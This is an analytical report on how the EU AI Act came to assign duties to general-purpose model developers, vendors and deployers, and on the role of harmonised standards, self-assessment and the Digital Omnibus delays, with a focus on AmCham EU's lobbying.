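On 6 August 2021, a few weeks after AmCham EU's first paper, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments concerning the European Commission's Proposed Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021) asked for an explicit rule that users who develop a general-purpose tool into a system for a high-risk use must meet the requirements. An industry letter that October, the *Joint Letter on AI Proposal* (2021), gave the example of a deepfake detector that a company offers openly through an API (an interface for other software) and that a police force then adopts. The signatories argued that such a company often has neither the knowledge nor the means to meet the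 duties for high-risk systems.

In November 2021 Slovenia, which then held the Council presidency, drafted an article that would have given these groups what they wanted. A general-purpose system would not have come under the law just because it was sold, and whoever gave it a regulated purpose would have become the provider. France reversed this in May 2022 with a text that would have applied some of the high-risk requirements directly to general-purpose systems that customers might use for high-risk purposes. Some MEPs, including Axel Voss of Germany, tabled similar amendments.

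In November 2022 AmCham EU argued that general-purpose tools and APIs are not AI systems in themselves, but become AI systems when customers decide what to use them for. It said the provider's duties should fall on whoever determines the intended purpose, and that regulating the tools themselves would raise developers' costs even if nobody used the tools for anything risky.

The Council kept France's approach in its general approach of December 2022, but the requirements would have applied only after the Commission had adapted them to general-purpose systems in an implementing act. Developers could also have avoided the duties by excluding all high-risk uses in their instructions, as long as they did so in good faith.

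Parliament finished its position after the release of ChatGPT and went further. It wrote rules for "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted by others to many tasks. Their developers would have had to reduce foreseeable risks, check their data sources, test the models' performance and security, register the models, and give documentation to the companies that built on them. These duties would have applied regardless of how a model was used.

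Industry groups opposed both positions. Mangin reports in *AI Act, fourteen organisations from industry sector call on European Parliament* that 14 associations asked Parliament in early 2023 to stay close to the Commission's text and to allocate responsibilities "properly along the value chain". That autumn CCIA Europe, an association of technology companies, led a statement by 15 associations that wanted the rules to cover only high-risk applications of general-purpose AI. This was very close to AmCham EU's position, but whether AmCham EU signed either document is unconfirmed. Mangin names only the associations of carmakers, retailers and software companies (ACEA, EuroCommerce and BSA), and CCIA Europe's announcement does not list its partners.

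### Why model developers ended up with duties

The argument against AmCham EU's position is that the company choosing the purpose may be unable to meet the obligations. A vendor of recruitment software has to document how its system was developed and examine the training data for bias. If the software runs on another company's model, the vendor did not choose that model's training data and may never see it. If the model ranks women's CVs lower than men's, the vendor can test for this, adjust the output or change supplier, but it usually cannot repair the model. The model's developer can, and one repair would help every company that builds on the model.

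AmCham EU's own test supports this argument. If duties should follow the ability to comply, the developer should document the model, because nobody else can. The paper's request for that test therefore conflicts with its request on general-purpose AI wherever a duty concerns a model's development rather than its use.

AmCham EU's objection was stronger against the French text. A developer can describe what its model does well and badly, but it cannot usefully assess the risks of recruitment, medical triage and exam marking together, and most customers will do none of these. The negotiators eventually settled on roughly this division, although as late as November 2023 France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead of binding rules on foundation models. Under Recital 101, model providers have "a particular role and responsibility along the AI value chain" because others build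 on their models.

Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the provider of a general-purpose AI model must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limitations and to meet their own duties;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law;
- publish a summary of the content it used for training.

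Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from the first two duties, unless the model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model might pose such risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Under Article 55, providers of these models must also evaluate and adversarially test them, reduce the systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against attack.

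These rules already apply, unlike those for high-risk systems. Article 53 took effect on 2 August 2025, according to the online copy of the Act at artificialintelligenceact.eu (*Article 53*). Providers of models that were on the market before that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to fine model providers since August 2026, and the Digital Omnibus did not amend Article 53 or the article on fines. A company that builds on a model can complain to the Commission if it thinks the model's provider has broken the rules. The Commission opened a form for these complaints on 31 July 2026 (*Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models*, 2026).

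A company that fine-tunes a model becomes its provider, and so responsible for it, only in exceptional cases, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The Commission's July 2025 guidelines set the threshold at a third of the computing power used to train the original model.

### A recruitment tool on another company's model

Suppose a vendor sells software that ranks job applicants using a language model developed by another company. A private employer buys the software, chooses and weights the selection criteria, and connects its own personnel records. The table shows what each company would have to do. The middle column applies the principles of AmCham EU's November 2022 paper, which would have left the vendor and employer to divide many of their obligations by contract.

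| Company | Proposal, 2021 | AmCham EU's preferred text | AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model developer | No duties specific to the model | None, because it did not choose recruitment as the purpose | Article 53 documentation, copyright policy and training summary; Article 55 if the model poses systemic risk; written agreement with the vendor |
| Vendor | All provider duties, including risk management, data quality, documentation, conformity assessment and monitoring after the sale | Provider duties that it is able to meet, including clear instructions; others by contract to the employer | All provider duties, plus written agreements with its suppliers |
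| Employer | Follow instructions, use relevant data, monitor, report incidents, keep logs | The same, plus shared accountability for continuing compliance and any duties in the contract | The same, plus competent oversight, representative data, and informing workers and applicants |

Choosing the criteria and weights probably does not make the employer the provider under the Act. A change is a substantial modification only if the vendor did not foresee or plan it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. A vendor that assesses the software across a wide range of settings therefore allows its customers to configure it within that range and remain deployers.

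Retraining the software on the employer's past hiring decisions is riskier. If the vendor had not planned for this and the retrained system favours the kind of people the employer used to hire, the employer may well have become the provider. The vendor would then stop being the provider of that version, but would have to help the employer comply. Since the 2026 amendment, this help explicitly includes, where relevant, technical documentation, information about known limitations and failures, and access for testing.

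The vendor's relationship with the model developer is less settled. The article on supply agreements originally covered "components" and similar inputs, and an amendment added AI models. But Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that a vendor often gets access to a model through a cloud company and has no contract with the developer. The cloud company may not have the information the vendor needs. If the software also calls a search engine, the search company may not know that its service is part of a high-risk system. Open-source models raise a similar difficulty, because their developers must make written agreements with providers of high-risk systems even though anyone can download the model without telling them.

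Schnurr wrote the paper for CERRE, a Brussels think tank, in a project that had support or input from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft. He warns that suppliers may refuse to serve high-risk uses if the duty to share information seems uncertain or excessive. Companies that supply models clearly have an interest in that argument, but the Act does leave the duty unclear, because it requires suppliers to give the "necessary" information without specifying what that is for a given kind of system.

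The employer is in a much weaker position if it uses a general-purpose chatbot instead of the vendor to rank applicants. Schnurr thinks this use would probably count as changing the chatbot's intended purpose, which would make the employer the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Article 16. The chatbot's maker would normally have to help, unless it has clearly specified that customers must not turn the chatbot into a high-risk system. In this case the Act comes close to what the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and AmCham EU asked for, and an employer with no technical staff might have to document a system it has used only through a chat window.

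## Technical standards and self-assessment

Article 15 of the AI Act requires a high-risk system to achieve "an appropriate level of accuracy", but sets no figure or test. The requirements on risk management, data and human oversight are just as general. AmCham EU supported the legislators' decisions to leave the detail to harmonised standards and, for most Annex III uses, including recruitment software, to let vendors assess their own compliance.

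### How a European standard gets legal force

artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describes how the Commission and the European standards bodies produce a harmonised standard:

1. The Commission drafts a request that sets out which parts of a law the standards should cover and by when. National governments' representatives approve it, and the standards bodies decide whether to accept it.
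2. A technical committee writes a draft. For the AI Act, this is Joint Technical Committee 21 (JTC 21) of CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies.
3. At the "enquiry" stage, the national bodies comment and vote on the draft. A formal vote on the final version normally follows.
4. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
5. The Commission reviews it and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal.

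A standard changes a company's legal position only once it is cited in the EU's Official Journal. Under Article 40, if a provider follows a cited standard, its system is presumed to meet the requirements that standard covers. An authority can still find fault with the system, but the provider does not have to prove from scratch that its methods were adequate. Providers may comply in some other way, though few are likely to want the extra work and uncertainty.

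An international standard does not by itself create a presumption of conformity with the Act, which the European Commission describes as "unique to harmonised standards". ISO/IEC 42001, which the worldwide bodies ISO and IEC published in December 2023, sets out how an organisation should run a management system for AI by assigning responsibilities, assessing risks, choosing controls and continually improving them. Outside auditors can certify a company against it, and the certificate may reassure customers in any country, but a certified vendor would still have to show a European authority that it met the Act.

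An American company that sells the same recruitment software in Europe, the United States and Japan would like the European and international standards to match. It could then write one set of procedures, train its staff once and reuse most of the evidence. If the standards differ, it needs a second set of procedures for Europe or has to run its whole business to the European standard. European firms have the same interest. Bitkom, a German technology association, wanted European standards to be compatible with ISO/IEC ones because this makes it easier to enter foreign markets (*Status and challenges in the standardization of high risk requirements*, 2025).

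EU law allows European standards to match international ones. Under the Vienna Agreement between CEN and ISO, CEN can adopt an international standard in full as a European one. The adopted standard gives a presumption of conformity only after the Commission cites it.

### AmCham EU's requests on standards

AmCham EU made its clearest requests for international standards in papers on trade rather than on the AI Act, and addressed them to the EU–US Trade and Technology Council. Its *Trade and Technology Council* (2021) announced its first priorities for the forum in September, two months after its AI Act paper. AmCham EU had already called for a "harmonised, international approach" in April, so the July paper probably contained something similar.

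AmCham EU's main request on AI in *Technology Standards*, its recommendations for one of the working groups, was for coherent rules on both sides of the Atlantic. AmCham EU hoped that cooperation on emerging technologies would produce "de facto global standards" and influence regulation elsewhere.

*Ready for take-off*, which AmCham EU wrote for the TTC's second ministerial meeting, held in Paris, was more specific. It urged the EU and US to define global standards for AI and to rely on "existing and successful industry-driven international standards". It also asked both sides to take account of the TTC's results in their own legislation, notably on AI. This was ambitious because MEPs and national governments were then amending the AI Act and would have had to accommodate the results of talks with a foreign government.

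On 15 December 2023, a week after the political agreement on the Act, AmCham EU's *EU-US Trade and Technology Council Fifth Ministerial* recommended aligning the definition of AI with those of the OECD and NIST, the US standards agency, as a step towards an international standard. It also called on the EU and US to carry out their Joint Roadmap, a plan for shared ways of measuring AI risks and trustworthiness.

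The EU-US Trade and Technology Council produced little that a company could use to show compliance. The EU and US published common AI terminology at the council's April 2024 meeting, according to AmCham EU's *The Trade and Technology Council's sixth ministerial meeting* (2024). Shared terms help people who draft standards, but they don't give vendors a way to test their software.

In its November 2022 paper on the Act itself, AmCham EU focused on leaving room for standards. It asked for flexible, general wording in Articles 9 to 15 and praised an amendment about "minimising risks more effectively while achieving an appropriate and proportionate balance" in carrying out the requirements. Article 9(4) of the final Act uses almost the same phrase but omits "and proportionate". Legislators also softened the proposal's requirement that training data be "free of errors and complete", which many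 companies considered impossible to meet, by adding "to the best extent possible".

### Articles 40 and 41 in the proposal and the Act

The presumption of conformity was already in Article 40 of the proposal. The final version extends it to general-purpose AI models and requires the people who write the standards to take into account existing international standards on AI, but only those "consistent with Union values, fundamental rights and interests". They can consider an ISO/IEC text and then write something different, so the requirement falls well short of a duty to align.

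Legislators changed Article 41 more. It lets the Commission write "common specifications", a substitute for harmonised standards that carries the same presumption. Under the proposal, the Commission could have done so whenever it found the standards insufficient or saw a specific safety or rights concern. The final Act makes this a fallback. The Commission must first have requested standards, and one of four things must have happened:

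- the standards bodies refused the request;
- they missed the deadline;
- their standards did not comply with the request;
- their standards did not sufficiently address fundamental rights.

Even then, the Commission can act only if it has not cited a suitable standard and does not expect to cite one within a reasonable time. A recital of the Act, reproduced on Springlex (2024), says the Commission should consider whether technical complexity explains a delay, and encourages it to work with international standards bodies on any specifications. These limits favour companies that prefer to help write standards in committee rather than have the Commission set them.

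### What the drafters did with international standards

According to The European Files, JTC 21 writes its own standards but adopts ISO/IEC texts it considers relevant, to keep its standards close to the international ones. So far it has adopted general texts more readily than ones that providers would use to show compliance.

| Subject | Standard | Origin | State of the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts and terms | EN ISO/IEC 22989 | International, adopted in Europe | Published |
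| Quality management | EN 18286 | European | Cited in the Official Journal in October 2026 |
| Risk management | prEN 18228 | European | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN 18229-1 | European | Draft sent out for enquiry in May 2026 |
| Logging | prEN ISO/IEC 24970 | Joint international text | Drafters had reached consensus when EN 18286 went to enquiry |

Quality management is the most important case for AmCham EU's members, because ISO/IEC 42001 already dealt with a similar subject. JTC 21 nevertheless wrote a new standard, which Smith calls "home-grown" in *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence*. It probably did so because ISO/IEC 42001 and the Act have different purposes. A company using ISO/IEC 42001 largely sets its own objectives for AI and decides which risks to accept, whereas Article 17 of the Act prescribes what a provider's quality system must contain, including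 procedures for monitoring systems after sale and reporting serious incidents to authorities.

The same difference appears in risk management. ISO/IEC 23894, the international guidance on AI risk, defines risk by its effect on an organisation's objectives, while the Act is concerned with harm to other people. A recruitment tool that unfairly rejects older applicants might pose little risk to the vendor's objectives if nobody complains. The European logging draft also suggests that JTC 21 did not think the joint text was enough on its own.

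According to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*, CEN and CENELEC adopted the quality management standard EN 18286 on 12 July 2026, and the Commission's decision citing it appeared on 14 October. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as the first standard supporting the Act and a clearer way to comply with Article 17.

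Following EN 18286, the standard for quality systems, may not give a vendor a presumption of conformity. In the European Commission's *Standardisation request AI Act*, that presumption covers Articles 9 to 15, which set requirements for the system itself, while the provider's duty to have a quality system comes from Article 17. Following the standard will be good evidence of a sound quality system, but the vendor will still need other standards, or its own reasoning, to show that its software is accurate enough or its data suitable.

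### Who checks the system

In November 2022, AmCham EU opposed the MEPs' amendments for outside assessment, arguing that Annex III systems were so varied that the process would be "fragmented at best and deficient at worst".

The final Article 43 keeps the Commission's preference for self-assessment:

- For seven of the eight areas in Annex III, including recruitment and credit scoring, the provider carries out the assessment itself.
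- For biometric systems, the provider may do so only if it has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications. Otherwise it needs a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved for this work.
- For AI in regulated products, the provider follows the procedure in the product law, which often involves a notified body.

AmCham EU therefore got what it wanted, although the Commission can still extend outside assessment to the other seven areas by delegated act. For biometrics, a provider with no standard to apply cannot choose self-assessment, so it will need an outside assessment if standards are late.

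Critics object that a vendor judging its own product has an interest in passing it. A vendor of recruitment software, for example, decides how to measure bias, runs the test and signs the declaration of conformity, and no outsider has to see the results before the software goes on sale. An authority can later demand the documents and impose a fine, but it first needs a reason to investigate. Rejected applicants would struggle to provide one because they see only their own rejection.

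AmCham EU's best reply is the shortage of qualified assessors. Few organisations had experience of auditing AI for discrimination, and a rushed certificate could give buyers false confidence. Notified bodies also have their own conflict of interest, because the companies they assess pay them. Jeppesen's argument that outside bodies would have to approve constant software updates is weaker, because Article 43 requires a new assessment only after a substantial modification. A vendor could release most routine updates without one. The shortage of assessors is a good reason to begin with self-assessment, but it will become less convincing as auditors gain experience.

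### Rights questions in a standards committee

Suppose the recruitment software shortlists 30 percent of male applicants and 24 percent of equally qualified women. Engineers can measure the gap, but deciding whether it is acceptable means judging what counts as discrimination. A standard could set a limit for the whole EU, but if it only requires the vendor to measure and document the gap, the vendor decides what is acceptable and then also assesses its own compliance.

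The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, questioned whether standards bodies can keep to "purely technical" decisions, as the EU's product-safety model assumes. It expected JTC 21 to favour standards about procedures and documentation, and suggested that the Commission use common specifications to deal with rights questions the committee avoided. It also suggested a benchmarking institute to develop more substantive standards. In *The role of standards and standardisation processes*, EDRi, a network of digital-rights groups, instead wanted the Act's own requirements to be detailed enough to leave no political or legal ambiguity, which was almost the opposite of AmCham EU's request for general wording.

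A complaint to the European Ombudsman concerned the transparency of AI standard-setting and the range of experts on the JTC 21 committee. The complainant also sent the Commission a legal paper in May 2025 arguing that the process must respect the rule of law.

The committee does admit other interests. It has a task group on inclusiveness, and the consumer body ANEC worked on EN 18286 from the start. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) reports ANEC's view that the standard strengthens safeguards for consumers. Still, the work takes years of meetings, which a large software company can sustain more easily than a charity. EDRi's approach is better for questions like the shortlisting gap, because voters can hold legislators responsible for the answer. AmCham EU's makes more sense for logging formats and test methods, which change too quickly for legislation.

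### Late standards and the postponement

The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until April 2025 to deliver the standards. It later moved the deadline to August 2026, when most high-risk duties were due to start, according to a presentation on the Council of the EU's website. Even with the later deadline, JTC 21 expected to deliver in the second half of 2026, leaving companies little or no time to apply the standards.

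In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided to skip the formal vote on delayed standards that passed their enquiry. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes this as an exceptional and temporary measure. The committee then deals with comments from the enquiry only in the next version of the standard. If a consumer group finds a serious gap during the enquiry, companies may therefore use the flawed version before the committee addresses the gap.

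Once the deadline had passed, the Commission could have considered common specifications, but it instead proposed a postponement in the Digital Omnibus on AI. The high-risk duties would have started once standards were available, and no later than 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in products (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2026). AmCham EU welcomed the new timeline in *Digital Omnibus* (2025), published the day after the proposal. It had been asking for simplification since at least July 2025, when it called for a balance between competitiveness, harmonised national laws and "technological openness".

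Other industry groups also wanted more time. DIGITALEUROPE's *AI omnibus a necessary pause to enable real simplification* (2026) pointed out that several countries had not finished setting up their authorities, so standards were only part of the problem.

AmCham EU published its position paper *Supporting artificial intelligence uptake through the AI Omnibus* (2026) on 11 March. Its main requests, listed on 24 March in *Reducing complexity in Europe’s digital rulebook* (2026), were to postpone the high-risk duties to December 2027, allow more time for transparency duties and remove registration for some narrow or procedural uses. AmCham EU then joined 14 other associations in BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), dated 10 April, which supported fixed dates and added further requests.

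| Request | Outcome |
|---|---|
| Fixed dates for high-risk duties | Granted: the Commission's final dates became the fixed ones |
| Twelve months' grace for labelling AI-generated content, including for new systems | Much less: the grace period ended on 2 December 2026 |
| Product laws moved from Section A to Section B of Annex I | Section A remains, but the Commission can limit duplicate requirements |
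| No registration for systems exempt from the high-risk class | Refused |

The labelling date comes from Record of Record's *EU AI Act omnibus agreement*, a news summary of the deal. The associations got less time than the six-month grace period the Commission originally proposed for systems on the market before 2 August 2026.

The request about Annex I would have had a larger effect. The AI Act's requirements apply directly to high-risk AI in products under Section A, such as medical devices and lifts. For products in Section B, such as cars and aircraft, they apply only through later changes to the product laws. The adopted text of the Digital Omnibus on AI instead lets the Commission limit particular requirements where a Section A law already gives equivalent protection. Manufacturers can therefore avoid some duplicate work, but only after the Commission has identified the overlap.

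The European Union cites the late standards as one reason for the amendment, along with delays in setting up national authorities and conformity assessment. Legislators chose fixed dates, which gave companies the certainty they had asked for but removed the Commission's link between the duties and the standards. If the standards on risk management or logging are late again, a recruitment vendor will still have to comply on 2 December 2027, and will have to work out for itself what the general wording requires.
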